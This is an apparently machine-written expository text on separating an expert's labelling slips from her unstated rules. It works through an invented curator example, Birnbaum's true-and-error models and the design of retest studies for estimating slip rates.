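# Telling an expert's slips from an expert's unstated rules

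## What can a disagreement between an expert's rules and choices mean?

Many computer systems learn to reproduce an expert's judgement, such as a librarian's in selecting papers or a clinician's in reading scans. The expert can state the rules she follows, or she can make decisions and leave the system to find the pattern in them. A model built from her rules and a model built from her decisions sometimes give different answers for the same item. The expert may have made a mistake, or she may have followed a rule she never put into words. These cases look alike from the outside, but the system should ignore the mistake and learn the rule.

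### Teaching by rules and teaching by choices

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compares teaching by language, where the teacher describes an underlying rule or a desired behaviour, with teaching by demonstration. Its experiments used artificial agents as teachers and learners. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks, but as the task grew harder, agents that used language improved and those that used demonstration got worse.

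With human pairs, the result depended on whether the teacher could see what the learner saw. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) describes a game in which a learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot towards objects whose value depended on shape and colour. After each round, a teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. When the teacher could see the same shapes and colours as the learner, the two methods worked about equally well, with mean scores of 100 for chat and 98 for demonstration. When the teacher saw only the values, demonstration scored 105 and chat scored 59, the same as having no teacher. But demonstrations could be ambiguous, since a teacher who picks up a pink circle leaves open whether the colour, the shape or the combination made it valuable. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour,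 and only those who had chat from a teacher with the same view favoured pink circles as strongly as their value warranted.

Language also comes in different forms, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, separate instructions from descriptions. In their setting, a guide advises tourists who are choosing mushrooms. Each mushroom *a* has features φ(*a*), such as "spotted" or "blue", and its reward is *w* · φ(*a*), where *w* holds the value of each feature. An instruction names the mushroom to take, while a description gives one entry of *w*, for example that blue is worth −2. In simulations, instructions led to higher rewards when the tourist would choose once, from a patch that the guide could see, and descriptions led to higher rewards when the tourist would later choose alone in unknown patches. The 2,772 messages from 99 participants followed the same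 pattern, and 96 participants used both forms.

A rule such as "exclude industry-funded work" is like a description in that it applies to items nobody has seen yet, and like an instruction in that it gives a verdict without the value behind it. If the expert dislikes industry funding because she distrusts selective reporting, she may well accept a sponsored trial that published all its data, and a learner who has only the rule cannot predict that.

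### The terms and an example

The *stated rules* are the rules the expert says govern her choices, written down before anyone compares them with those choices. A *rule-derived model* is a procedure that applies the stated rules to an item and returns a verdict, or no verdict if no rule applies. A *choice-derived model* is fitted to the expert's recorded choices and predicts her verdict on an item.

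An expert's stated rules and her choices are both evidence of her *intent*, the verdict she would stand by on an item after attending to it properly. A *slip* is a recorded choice that differs from her intent because she misread the item, wasn't paying attention or pressed the wrong key. The slips in a set of choices make up its *label noise*. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines label noise in much the same way, as a difference between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgement. An *unstated rule* is a consistent pattern in the expert's intent that her stated rules omit or contradict.

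An invented example will serve throughout. A curator screens 1,000 papers for a medical reading list and states three rules: include randomised trials with at least 100 participants, exclude industry-funded work, and exclude animal studies. If an inclusion rule and an exclusion rule both apply, the exclusion takes precedence. Her choices are as follows.

| Verdict under the rules | She includes | She excludes | Total |
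|---|---|---|---|
| Include | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Exclude | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| None | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The rules cover 800 papers, and she departs from them on 60 + 60 = 120, or 15%. The table is consistent with any number of those 120 being slips, from none to all. Narrowing that range requires an estimate of her slip rate, the probability that a single recorded choice is a slip. There may also be slips among the 680 papers on which she and the rules agree. If she meant to include an industry-funded trial but pressed the wrong key, the record would show her following her rule.

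Her three rules gave no verdict on the remaining 200 papers, so her choices could not depart from the rules. Any measure of agreement has to treat these papers separately. She still chose 120 of them and turned down 80, so something other than the rules guided her, even if it was only a general impression of quality.

### Three comparisons

The 15% is the rate of disagreement between the rules and her *recorded choices*, so it includes every slip she made on a covered paper, except those that happened to make her choice agree with the rules.

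Comparing the rules with the *choice-derived model* can give a very different figure from the same data. A crude model might have the rules' verdict as its only input. She included 80% of the papers that the rules would include and 12% of those that they would exclude, so this model predicts "include" for the first group and "exclude" for the second. It agrees with the rules on all 800 papers, so the comparison shows none of her 120 departures from them, whatever their cause. A model flexible enough to memorise her choice on each paper would reproduce all 120, slips included. A useful model falls between these extremes, smoothing over isolated slips but keeping regularities. How well it does this depends on the features it receives and the number of choices it is fitted to, and some of its disagreements with the rules will be its own errors.

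Either model should be judged against the expert's *intent*, but nobody can make that comparison directly. A good score against the recorded choices is not a substitute, as Resnick and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose that the recorded labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier then scores 90% against them. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items gets the same score if it repeats the wrong label on the 10% of items that are mislabeled and makes its other mistakes on another 10% whose labels are right.

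More observation would not close this gap. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns: a reward function *R*, which captures what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which captures all the skill, bias and error that turn wants into actions. The person's behaviour is *p*(*R*). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. The same table would result if the curator wanted what her rules prescribe and slipped 120 times, if she wanted exactly what she chose and never slipped, or if she wanted the opposite of everything she chose and failed every time.

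Preferring the simplest account does not help either, because reversing both the planner and the reward function gives one about as complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and cannot get these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Their result concerns an observer who only watches. An expert can also look again and answer questions, but relying on her answers requires an assumption of the kind they call for, namely that her considered second verdict is closer to what she wants than her first. The definition of intent includes that assumption. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) relies on it too. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanations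 made sense, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still endorsed their own explanation. Annotators endorsed 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. However, they read their colleagues' explanations at the same sitting, so some of the other 221 may reflect persuasion rather than a slip in the first round.

### Five causes of a disagreement

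The disagreement may mean that the expert made a **slip**. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise that varies from one session to the next. The paper's example of situational noise is an annotator who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth on one occasion and rejects it on another, which is a slip in the sense used here. Hard items may lead to more slips, but difficulty alone does not make a choice a slip.

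A disagreement may mean that the expert follows a rule she has not stated. An annotator's stable tendency counts as error if all annotators are aiming at one shared truth, but Chew and colleagues also give a version of their model in which each annotator has their own truth. That version suits a single expert whose judgement is the target. If the curator always leaves out large trials that report only laboratory values, that habit is part of what she intends, whether or not she has ever mentioned it. People often find such rules only while judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), one of nine practitioners who graded a language model's output reported discovering "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" (the written instructions to the model) while grading.

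**A stated rule badly worded or wrongly applied.** In the same experiment, no participant wanted entities with hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike", and another meant only that it should drop the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character. The check agreed with the second person's grades but not the first's. The curator's funding rule could be misapplied in the same way. A program that treats a free supply of tablets as industry funding will exclude trials she did not mean to exclude.

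Applying a rule feature by feature can also give a stricter result than people reach when they judge the whole case. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked one group of online workers factual questions about pictures and comments, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and then applied a rule to the answers. A second group read the rule and judged violations directly. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher in the first group in all four settings, by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group what the judgement was for did not remove the difference. The study compared different people working under someone else's rules, so the size of the gap may not be the same when an expert's choices are compared with her own rules. Its direction is still a reason to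 check the rule-derived model before doubting the expert.

Rules can also conflict. The curator's three rules, as worded, do not determine how to treat a large industry-funded trial, so the example needed an extra convention. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) reports that experts disagreed substantially more over sentences that fell under several categories of criteria than over sentences that fell under one. Resolving such a conflict requires a tie-breaking rule rather than the tighter definition that a vague criterion needs.

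**A badly fitted choice-derived model.** This cause arises only when a model fitted to the curator's choices is used in place of her recorded choices. The model may lack a feature she uses, such as a funding statement that appears in the full text but not in the abstract. It may also rely on the wrong one of several features that occur together, like the learners who watched a teacher pick up pink circles. This cause cannot explain any of the curator's 120 departures, because they involve no fitted model.

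**The expert may have changed her mind.** *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this "criteria drift", and five of the nine practitioners reinterpreted a criterion as they graded. Two of them at first failed any output with even one entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* describes the same shift in the curator's line of work, where reviewers implicitly adjust their inclusion and exclusion criteria over time. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that some apparent drift is a response to the particular outputs being graded. A curator who relaxes her standards during a poor batch may return to them the following week. If the change is real, neither the early choice nor the late one is a slip, since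 each matched her intent at the time.

One practitioner's behaviour fits none of the five causes neatly. The practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that problems which look the same in the labels need different fixes. They cite annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them. This cannot help when the instructions are at fault. Harvey and colleagues define an error as a failure to follow the instructions. That definition suits hired annotators, but it would count all 120 of the curator's departures from her written rules as errors, even where she followed a better rule than the ones she wrote down.

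Suppose the 60 large trials she left out all report only laboratory values, and she meant to leave them out. Someone who mistakes these choices for slips will delete or reverse them before fitting the choice-derived model. The model will then recommend such trials, which make up a fifth of the papers that the rules would include, and the data will no longer contain any evidence of why she refused them.

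Now suppose that the 60 were slips, and that eight of them happened to involve children. A new rule, "exclude trials in children", would fit those eight perfectly. Each slip had left one paper off the list, but the rule would exclude every trial in children from then on, and it would look like the curator's own policy.

Automatic rule-writing carries this second risk. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had a language model mark up ten biomedical abstracts under written guidelines. They grouped its departures from the reference labels and had a model turn the most frequent group into a new rule. They required each rule to state when it does not apply and discarded any revision that brought no improvement. But they measured improvement on the same ten abstracts, so a rule that fitted mistakes in the reference labels could be kept.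 Testing on their separate set of 100 abstracts is more likely to expose such a rule.

Misidentifying the other causes also creates problems. If someone mistakes a misapplied funding rule for an unstated rule, they will add a string of exceptions to the guidelines when they only needed to define "industry". If someone mistakes the model's poor fit for a slip by the curator, they will correct her using a model that had no access to the funding statement. If she changed her mind halfway through the 1,000 papers and nobody noticed, the fitted model will blend her old and new standards and predict verdicts that she would not have given at either time.

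## How much disagreement would slips alone produce?

The curator departs from her stated rules on 15% of the papers those rules cover. That figure alone is consistent with any mixture of slips and unstated rules, but showing her some of the papers again narrows the possibilities. If her intent stays the same, a changed answer means that one of the two answers was a slip, so we can estimate how often she slips from how many answers change.

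### From changed answers to a slip rate

Suppose that each recorded choice is a slip with probability *e*, whatever the paper and whatever she answered before. Her two answers to a paper differ if she slips exactly once. She slips only the first time with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and only the second time with the same probability. Her self-disagreement, the share of retested papers on which her answers differ, is therefore

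2*e*(1 − *e*).

If she slips on both occasions, her answers match and neither slip shows up in this figure.

In the example, the curator judges 200 of the covered papers again without seeing her earlier answers, and she changes 19 of them, or 9.5%. Setting 2*e*(1 − *e*) equal to 0.095 gives a slip rate *e* of 5%. The other solution, 95%, would mean that she almost always records the opposite of what she means. The slip rate is roughly half the self-disagreement rate because each changed answer comes from one slip, which could have happened in either round.

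The next step uses the departure rate *d*, the share of covered papers on which her intent differs from the rules' verdict. A recorded departure can come about in two ways. She may mean to depart and record her choice correctly, with probability *d*(1 − *e*), or she may mean to follow the rules and slip, with probability (1 − *d*)*e*. Together these give a disagreement with the rules of

*d* + *e* − 2*de*.

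If she always meant to follow her rules, *d* would be zero and slips alone would produce 5% disagreement, or 40 of the 800 papers. She departed from her rules on 120 papers, or 15%. Solving for *d* gives (0.15 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10), or about 11%, which means she intended to depart from them on about 89 papers.

Of her 120 recorded departures, about 84 match her intent and 36 are slips. On four or five more papers, she meant to depart from the rules, but a slip produced the answer they would have given. Because of these papers, the estimate is 89 rather than 80, the result of subtracting 40 from 120.

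### The ceiling on agreement

Rules that gave the curator's intent on every covered paper would still agree with only 95% of her recorded choices, because the other 5% are slips. Resnick and colleagues described the same limit for a perfect classifier scored against imperfect labels. Her present rules agree with 85% of her choices, so better rules can remove only 10 of the 15 percentage points of disagreement. If revised rules agree with 99% of her choices, they probably reproduce some of her slips.

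Her agreement with herself is too low to use as this ceiling. Her second answers match her first on 90.5% of papers, since both sets contain slips. A perfect set of rules would add no slips, so it would match her first answers more often than her second answers do.

### Which departures come back

The retest also shows whether she departs from the rules on the same papers again. She departs both times if she means to and records it correctly twice, or if she means to follow the rules and slips twice. The probability is

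*d*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *d*)*e*².

The table gives the expected number of papers out of 200 under three accounts of her behaviour. All three predict 30 departures on each pass (round of judging).

| First pass, then second pass | *e* = 5%, *d* = 11% | All slips: *e* = 15%, *d* = 0 | No slips: *e* = 0, *d* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs, departs | 20.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Departs, follows the rules | 9.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
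| Follows the rules, departs | 9.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Follows the rules both times | 160.5 | 144.5 | 170 |

With a slip rate of 5%, about 68% of her first-pass departures should recur. If all her departures were slips, only 15% would recur, and she would change her answer on 51 of the 200 papers (25.5%) instead of the 19 she did change.

The recurrence rate, however, adds no further evidence because it follows from the other two figures. If she departs from the rules on 15% of papers in each pass and changes 9.5% of her answers, the recurrence rate must be 1 − 0.095 / (2 × 0.15), or 68%. Comparing the number of changes towards the rules with the number away from them does provide an independent check. Slips should produce about as many of each, so a 10–9 split of the 19 changes would be unremarkable. A split at least as uneven as 15–4 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and would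 suggest that her standards had shifted between passes.

By the same figures, a recorded departure has about a 70% chance of matching her intent before the retest. If she departs again, the chance rises to 98%. If she doesn't, the two opposite answers cancel out and the chance falls to 11%, the same as for a covered paper that nobody has looked at.

The double-pass method, an older technique in the psychology of perception, uses the same design. An observer tries to detect something faint, such as a tone in hiss, over a long series of trials, then repeats the series with the same hiss. Because the stimuli are identical, researchers attribute changed answers to variability within the observer, which they call internal noise. If the observer wrongly hears a tone in the same trial on both passes, the likely cause is something in that burst of hiss. Counting changed answers misses consistent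 mistakes like this.

### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators have developed this reasoning into a family of *true-and-error models*, which they use to test whether people really break certain principles of rational choice or only appear to because they make errors. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, introduces the problem with a choice between two gambles, one of which always pays at least as much as the other and sometimes pays more. If 25% of people choose the worse gamble, we cannot tell from that figure alone how many of these choices were errors, just as we could not with the curator's 15%.

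Presenting the same choice twice can show whether slips alone explain the disagreement. In Birnbaum's invented data for 100 people, 65 choose the better gamble both times, 15 choose the worse one both times, and 20 switch, ten in each direction. That switching rate implies an error rate of 11.3%, and about 18% of the people then truly prefer the worse gamble. If 64 people had chosen the better gamble both times, 4 had chosen the worse one both times, and 32 had switched, 16 in each direction, an error rate of 20% would have explained every choice of the worse gamble.

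The calculation assumes that a person's true preference on a problem stays the same throughout a short session, and that errors occur independently of one another and less than half the time. Error rates may differ between problems. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, lists misreading the problem, misremembering the information or the decision, and pressing the wrong button as sources of error. Real changes of preference do not count as errors.

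These errors are close to what this reference calls slips, but a "true" preference is not quite the same as intent. Birnbaum calls a preference "true" if it systematically drives a person's choices in a given experiment. He does not assume that the person would keep to it if someone pointed out their mistake.

The two presentations also make it possible to test the model. The counts of the four possible response patterns must add up to 100, so three are free to vary. Estimating the preference rate and the error rate leaves one degree of freedom, which tests whether switches are equally common in both directions. If 20 people had switched one way and five the other, the model would have failed.

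The model can also handle rules that apply to several choices at once. Under the curator's 100-participant threshold, for example, she should not include a trial with 60 participants and reject an otherwise identical one with 150. The inconsistency is visible only when the two choices are compared, and a slip on either could create or hide it.

Birnbaum's main example is *transitivity*, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Choosing between each pair of three gambles can produce eight patterns, two of which are circular (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, or the reverse). A person with transitive preferences can produce a circular pattern through a single error. If the error rate on each choice is 10%, the chance of making only that error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%.

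When people make all three choices twice, there are 64 possible response patterns, and 63 of their counts are free to vary. The model predicts these counts from only ten numbers, seven for the shares of people with each true pattern (the eighth follows from the rest) and three for the error rates. To test transitivity, Birnbaum refits the model assuming that no one's true pattern is circular and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

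### When one slip rate is not enough

The curator may slip more often in one direction than the other. When she is tired, she might fall back on her written rules for papers she would normally treat as exceptions. Let *e* now be her slip rate when she means to follow the rules and *f* her slip rate when she means to depart from them.

Two presentations of a choice are not enough to determine both error rates. In Birnbaum's data for 100 people, the model fits perfectly if the share who truly prefer the better gamble is anything from about 65% to 85%. At 65%, the two error rates would be 3% and 35%, and at 80%, they would be 10% and 16%. Under the model, switches in the two directions are equally likely whatever the error rates are, so the second count of switches can test the model but adds no information about the rates. That leaves two useful numbers for estimating three unknowns, the share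 and the two error rates.

A third presentation provides just enough information, because the shares of items with zero, one, two or three departures give three independent numbers. A fourth presentation adds another number, which can test the fit. Birnbaum instead fitted three related problems together, each presented twice. With separate error rates, there were 13 unknowns, still far fewer than the 63 available counts.

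The curator's two passes are consistent with a wide range of values for *d*. If she never slips when she means to depart, *d* is about 10%, or 80 papers. If all her slips occur on papers where she means to depart, *d* is about 22%, or 176 papers. The single-rate estimate of 89 papers is near the bottom of that range.

Birnbaum's models usually describe a mixture of people, some of whom prefer one gamble and some the other. When one person returns for many sessions, the models describe a mixture of sessions instead. Birnbaum (2013) points out in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* that the equations are the same in both cases but their meaning differs. The curator is one person and her mixture is over items, so *d* is the share of papers on which she means to depart.

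The formula 2*e*(1 − *e*) assumes that every paper has the same slip rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true, since a confusing abstract is easier to misread than a clear one. If slip rates vary, using the formula to infer the average rate from the expert's changed answers gives too low a figure. A few very confusing papers can account for many slips, but even a paper she decides by tossing a coin will produce a changed answer only half the time.

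A cruder calculation avoids this assumption. If she means to follow the rules on a paper but slips with probability *e*, her two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This is at least *e*, the chance that she slips on the first pass, as long as *e* is no more than one half. Changed answers make up 9.5% of the total, so slips can account for at most 9.5 of the 15 percentage points of disagreement. She must have meant to depart from the rules on at least 5.5% of the covered papers, or 44. This minimum allows every paper to have its own slip rate, but it still requires slips to be independent between passes, and it takes the figures from the 200 retested papers at face value.

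### Apparent violations that were mostly errors

Birnbaum's 2023 study shows how much difference the correction can make. The main analysis covered 220 of the 260 undergraduates in the study. Birnbaum analysed the other 40 separately because their answers to repeated problems were too inconsistent. Participants chose between gambles with three equally likely cash prizes, such as one paying $15, $15 or $3 against a sure $10. The gambles came in four sets of three, designed to tempt people into circular preferences. Participants made each choice four times, twice in each of two blocks of trials.

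Nearly 9% of the response patterns were circular. After Birnbaum allowed for errors, which he estimated at roughly 6% to 12% per choice, the figure fell to 3%. So about two thirds of the apparent violations of transitivity were probably errors. Adding back the 40 inconsistent participants did not change the rounded estimate.

Error probably doesn't explain the remaining 3%. If everyone had transitive preferences, error alone should have led only one or two of the 220 people to repeat a circular pattern within a block. The actual number ranged from three to nine across the four sets of gambles and two blocks. Birnbaum considers the effect statistically significant but too small to be the basis of a general theory of decision making.

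### Violations that remained

The same experiment tested *dominance*, the principle that people should choose an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. One problem offered a choice between a certain $8 and a prize of $10, $9 or $8, depending on the colour of a marble. Participants saw this problem once in each block and chose the certain $8 in 25% of their answers.

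If all these answers had been errors, about 14 of the 220 participants should have chosen the certain $8 both times, but 34 did. The model's estimated error rate was 10%, and an estimated 18% of people systematically preferred the worse gamble. In the three other dominance problems, 19%, 10% and 9% of answers violated dominance, and the estimates corrected for error were 12%, 7% and 4%.

The violations came mostly from the 89 participants who had favoured sure things in other problems, where neither gamble dominated the other. Their corrected violation rate for the $8 problem was 45%, compared with 3% among the other 131. The 89 behaved as if they were following an unstated rule to take the safe option, which in this problem meant refusing a gamble that could not pay less than the safe option. In two problems where the safer gamble was also the better one, their violation rates were only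 12% and 6%.

Birnbaum suspects that the experiment encouraged this shortcut, because almost every problem paired a safe gamble with a riskier one. He could tell from the repeated answers that the violations were not just errors, but he needed the participants' other choices to work out what rule they might be following.

His 2021 study is closer to the curator's case because it examined people one at a time. The 22 participants saw every problem twice in each of 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. No plausible slip rate would explain the answers of two people described in Birnbaum's later account of this experiment, who chose the dominated gamble on 60 out of 60 tests but were almost perfectly consistent across 720 other trials.

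For the same four sets of gambles, the estimated rate of circular preferences was 14% in the longer experiment and 3% in the shorter one. One possible reason is that several participants developed circular preferences only after many sessions. If so, some of the systematic behaviour found over many repeats may be a habit that the repeats helped to form.

### Are repeated answers independent?

The true-and-error model attributes all changes of answer within a session to error. In a model by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, people's preferences themselves vary, so on each occasion they choose between gambles according to one of several possible rankings. Applied to the curator, this would mean that some of her 19 changed answers were not slips, because her own judgment of those papers varied.

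Because every ranking in this model is transitive, the choice proportions must satisfy the triangle inequality: the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of B over C, minus that of A over C, cannot exceed 1. Regenwetter and his colleagues presented 18 people with each pair of gambles 20 times and found that the condition held well. Their statistical test treated the 20 answers to each pair as independent draws with a constant probability.

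In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected that proportions discard the information needed to judge transitivity. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 blocks of trials, and have the reverse preferences in the other 34. These preferences are circular in every block, but the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which satisfies the inequality. A person who is transitive in every block can produce almost the same proportions. Only the combinations of answers within each block reveal the difference. Birnbaum also doubted that answers were independent, and argued that the evidence better supported independent *errors*.

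Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended the independence assumption in *Reply* (2013). They applied an existing test that counts how often consecutive answers to the same pair differ. If each answer is an independent draw with probability θ, the expected share of differences is 2θ(1 − θ), the self-disagreement formula with θ in place of *e*. About 3% of their 540 tests were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also criticised two tests that Birnbaum had devised and used to find violations of independence in the same data. When they simulated independent answers, tests that should have produced false alarms 5% of the time did so between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time, and the rate depended on which choice they labelled a success.

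Cha and colleagues criticized the true-and-error model for letting preferences change between blocks but not within them, although participants don't know where the researcher has drawn the boundaries. Without this restriction, the model could fit any data, since every changed answer could count as a change of preference. They added that a model with one fixed preference also implies independent answers, and would lead to a wrong interpretation of the hypothetical data that Birnbaum had used against Regenwetter's method.

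In his 2013 answer, Birnbaum called the version with one fixed preference a special case of the true-and-error model. When preferences differ between blocks, errors can be independent even though the answers are not. Suppose that someone truly prefers B in 63% of blocks and makes errors 11% of the time. This person chooses B on 60% of trials. If a problem appears twice in each block, independent answers would both be B in 36% of blocks, but the true-and-error model predicts 50%. Data can still refute the model, because it predicts that switches to B and away from B within a block should be equally common. This test requires at least two presentations of a problem within a block, which the experiment by Regenwetter and his colleagues did not have.

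The true-and-error model depends on a decision about when preferences may change, but once a researcher has made that decision, the data can contradict the model. Birnbaum's 2021 study gives fairly clear evidence that answers are not independent over long periods. For 21 of the 22 participants, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. If answers were independent, only about half the participants should show this pattern, and the modest irregularities in false alarm rates that Cha and colleagues found could hardly explain the gap. But the study covered 30 sessions, whereas Regenwetter and his colleagues collected their data in one, so the study does not show that their participants' answers were dependent.

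*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the model to include this kind of drift, with preferences that tend to persist from one session to the next and change gradually. Birnbaum and Wan call two presentations within a session *replications* and presentations in different sessions *repetitions*. Only replications provide a direct estimate of error, because a person's preferences may change between sessions. If the curator sees a paper again a month later, that is a repetition, and she could answer differently because she has changed her mind.

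The dispute matters less for her than it does for theories of choice. If each covered paper had the same 15% chance of a departure on each pass, she would depart twice on 4.5 of the 200 papers, as in the all-slips column. Her 19 changed answers imply that she departed twice on about 20. That rules out a uniform chance of departure, but she might still be undecided about some papers. The minimum of 44 intended departures holds even if she decides some papers by tossing a coin. The two accounts differ in how to treat the changed answers. If she slipped, someone could restore the correct verdict, but if she is torn about a paper, there may be no correct verdict to restore.

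### What happens when the assumptions fail

In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) tested the model on nearly 60 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 sessions and two presentations of every problem per session. Half came from a transitive process and half from a process with circular preferences. In some data sets, true preferences changed within a session, which the model does not allow. In others, error rates depended on the true preference, although the fitted version of the model assumed they did not.

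The model correctly distinguished transitive from circular processes in every case, and its tests of fit detected every violation of the assumptions. Its estimates were less reliable. When preferences changed within sessions, it overestimated error rates because it counted the changes as errors. When people with a particular preference made more errors, it underestimated how common that preference was.

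These results are encouraging, but Birnbaum is the model's main developer, and he and Quan say they have no general proof. Their samples were also far larger than what a curator provides by judging 200 papers twice. A test of fit based on 19 changed answers could easily miss a violation that 10,000 sessions would reveal.

The errors still run in the same direction in her case. Suppose that between passes she changed her mind on eight of the 200 papers, four in each direction, so that the balance of her changed answers didn't reveal it. Her true slip rate would be about 3% instead of 5%, and she would have meant to depart on about 13% of the covered papers instead of 11%. An unnoticed change of mind would make her seem more careless than she is and her unstated rules seem rarer. A slip that she repeats on the second pass has the opposite effect, because it looks like an intended departure.

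## How should a repeated-item study be run?

The estimates of the curator's slip rate come from 200 papers that she judged twice. They depend on which papers she sees again, how many, how long she waits and what she does in between. The choice of papers alone could move the estimate from 5% to 20%.

### Which papers to repeat

Retesting only the 120 papers on which she departed from her rules, the only ones anyone doubts, would overstate her slip rate. A slip on a paper where she means to follow her rules produces a departure, so slips are much more common in this group. About 36 of the 120 are slips, compared with four or five of the 680 papers on which she and the rules agree. The table shows what a retest of each group should find if her true slip rate is 5%.

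| Papers retested | Number | Expected changes | Share changed | Slip rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures only | 120 | 38 | 32% | 20% |
| Agreements only | 680 | 38 | 5.6% | 3% |
| All covered papers | 800 | 76 | 9.5% | 5% |

Someone who retested only the departures would estimate a slip rate of 20%. Since that is higher than her 15% rate of departures, they would conclude that she had no unstated rules. All 38 changes would also be towards her stated rules, because she had already departed from them on every paper in the retest. She would seem to be following those rules more closely, even though her standards had not changed.

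A comparison group helps show how much of the change in repeated scores is ordinary variation. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their first scores had differed by more than 50 points on some of these texts and by less than 3 on others, which served as a control set. Scores changed most on the texts with the largest initial disagreement, but they also changed on the control texts, mostly by up to 25 points. Some of the change on the disputed texts was therefore ordinary variation.

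The slip rate should come from a random sample of the covered papers. A sample of 200 will include about 30 departures. The curator can also judge the other 90 departures again, because her second answer is good evidence of whether she meant a particular departure, but those 90 should not count toward the slip rate. If they are mixed in with the random sample, she cannot tell which papers are in dispute. The 200 papers that her rules don't cover need a separate sample.

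Some repeats occur naturally. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one annotator who corrected grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents, which repeat the same formulas. The annotator saw identical or nearly identical word sequences weeks or months apart, with no record of the earlier decisions, and gave the same analysis 99.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of label. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, since stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently. A curator might get similar repeats when two databases list the same trial, but trials that appear in several databases may not be typical of her list.

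### How many papers to repeat

If a share *p* of *n* retested papers change, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 19 changes in 200, the change rate is 9.5%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points, or roughly 5% to 14%. That range corresponds to slip rates of about 3% to 7%. Even 7% is less than half of the 15% disagreement with her rules. These slip rates imply that she meant to depart from the rules on 72 to 103 papers, with a best estimate of 89.

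She needs fewer repeats to test whether all her departures are slips than to estimate her slip rate. In a sample of 50 papers, she would change about 13 answers if all her departures were slips, and about five if her slip rate were 5%. If every departure were a slip, she would change five or fewer answers less than 1% of the time, so 50 papers are probably enough to reject that explanation. They are not enough for a good estimate of the slip rate, because the margin on her self-disagreement would be about 8 percentage points. Retesting all 800 papers would reduce the margin to 2 points but take four times as much work as retesting 200.

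The formula also treats each paper as a separate piece of evidence. If most of her slips happened on one afternoon when she was tired, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Choosing papers from many of her original sessions makes one bad afternoon less likely to dominate the result.

Her slip rate is harder to estimate for small groups of papers, because a random sample includes too few of them. Suppose that 40 of the covered papers are trials in children. A random sample of one paper in four will include about ten of them. At her usual rate, she would change about one answer, with a 37% chance of changing none. Even if she changed none, her true self-disagreement on these papers could be as high as 31%, which corresponds to a slip rate of 19%.

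*Pooling* means borrowing evidence from other papers. The simplest version assumes that she slips equally often on trials in children and on everything else, and uses the 5% estimated from all 200 repeats. A less drastic version weights the group's own results by their number. If she changed three of the ten answers, the raw rate of changed answers would be 30%. Counting her overall rate of 9.5% as if it came from 30 further papers lowers the estimate to about 15%. The choice of 30 depends on how similar we believe the groups are, and with many groups it can be estimated from the data.

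Pooling can also hide a real difference. If trials in children have unusually confusing abstracts, using the overall rate will make her departures on them look more deliberate than they are. Someone who suspects this could group all the papers with confusing abstracts, whatever their subject, and compare them with the rest. They could also retest all 40 trials in children, but at her usual rate that would produce only about four changes.

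Researchers can also pool repeats from different sessions. Twenty repeats in each of ten sessions add up to 200, and they may show whether the expert's slip rate is rising or falling.

### How many times to show each paper

If the curator has time for 200 extra judgements, she will estimate her slip rate slightly more precisely by rejudging 200 papers once each than by rejudging 100 papers twice each. A third showing is worth the effort if her slip rate may depend on whether she means to follow the rules, because two showings are not enough to separate her slip rate when she means to follow them from her slip rate when she doesn't.

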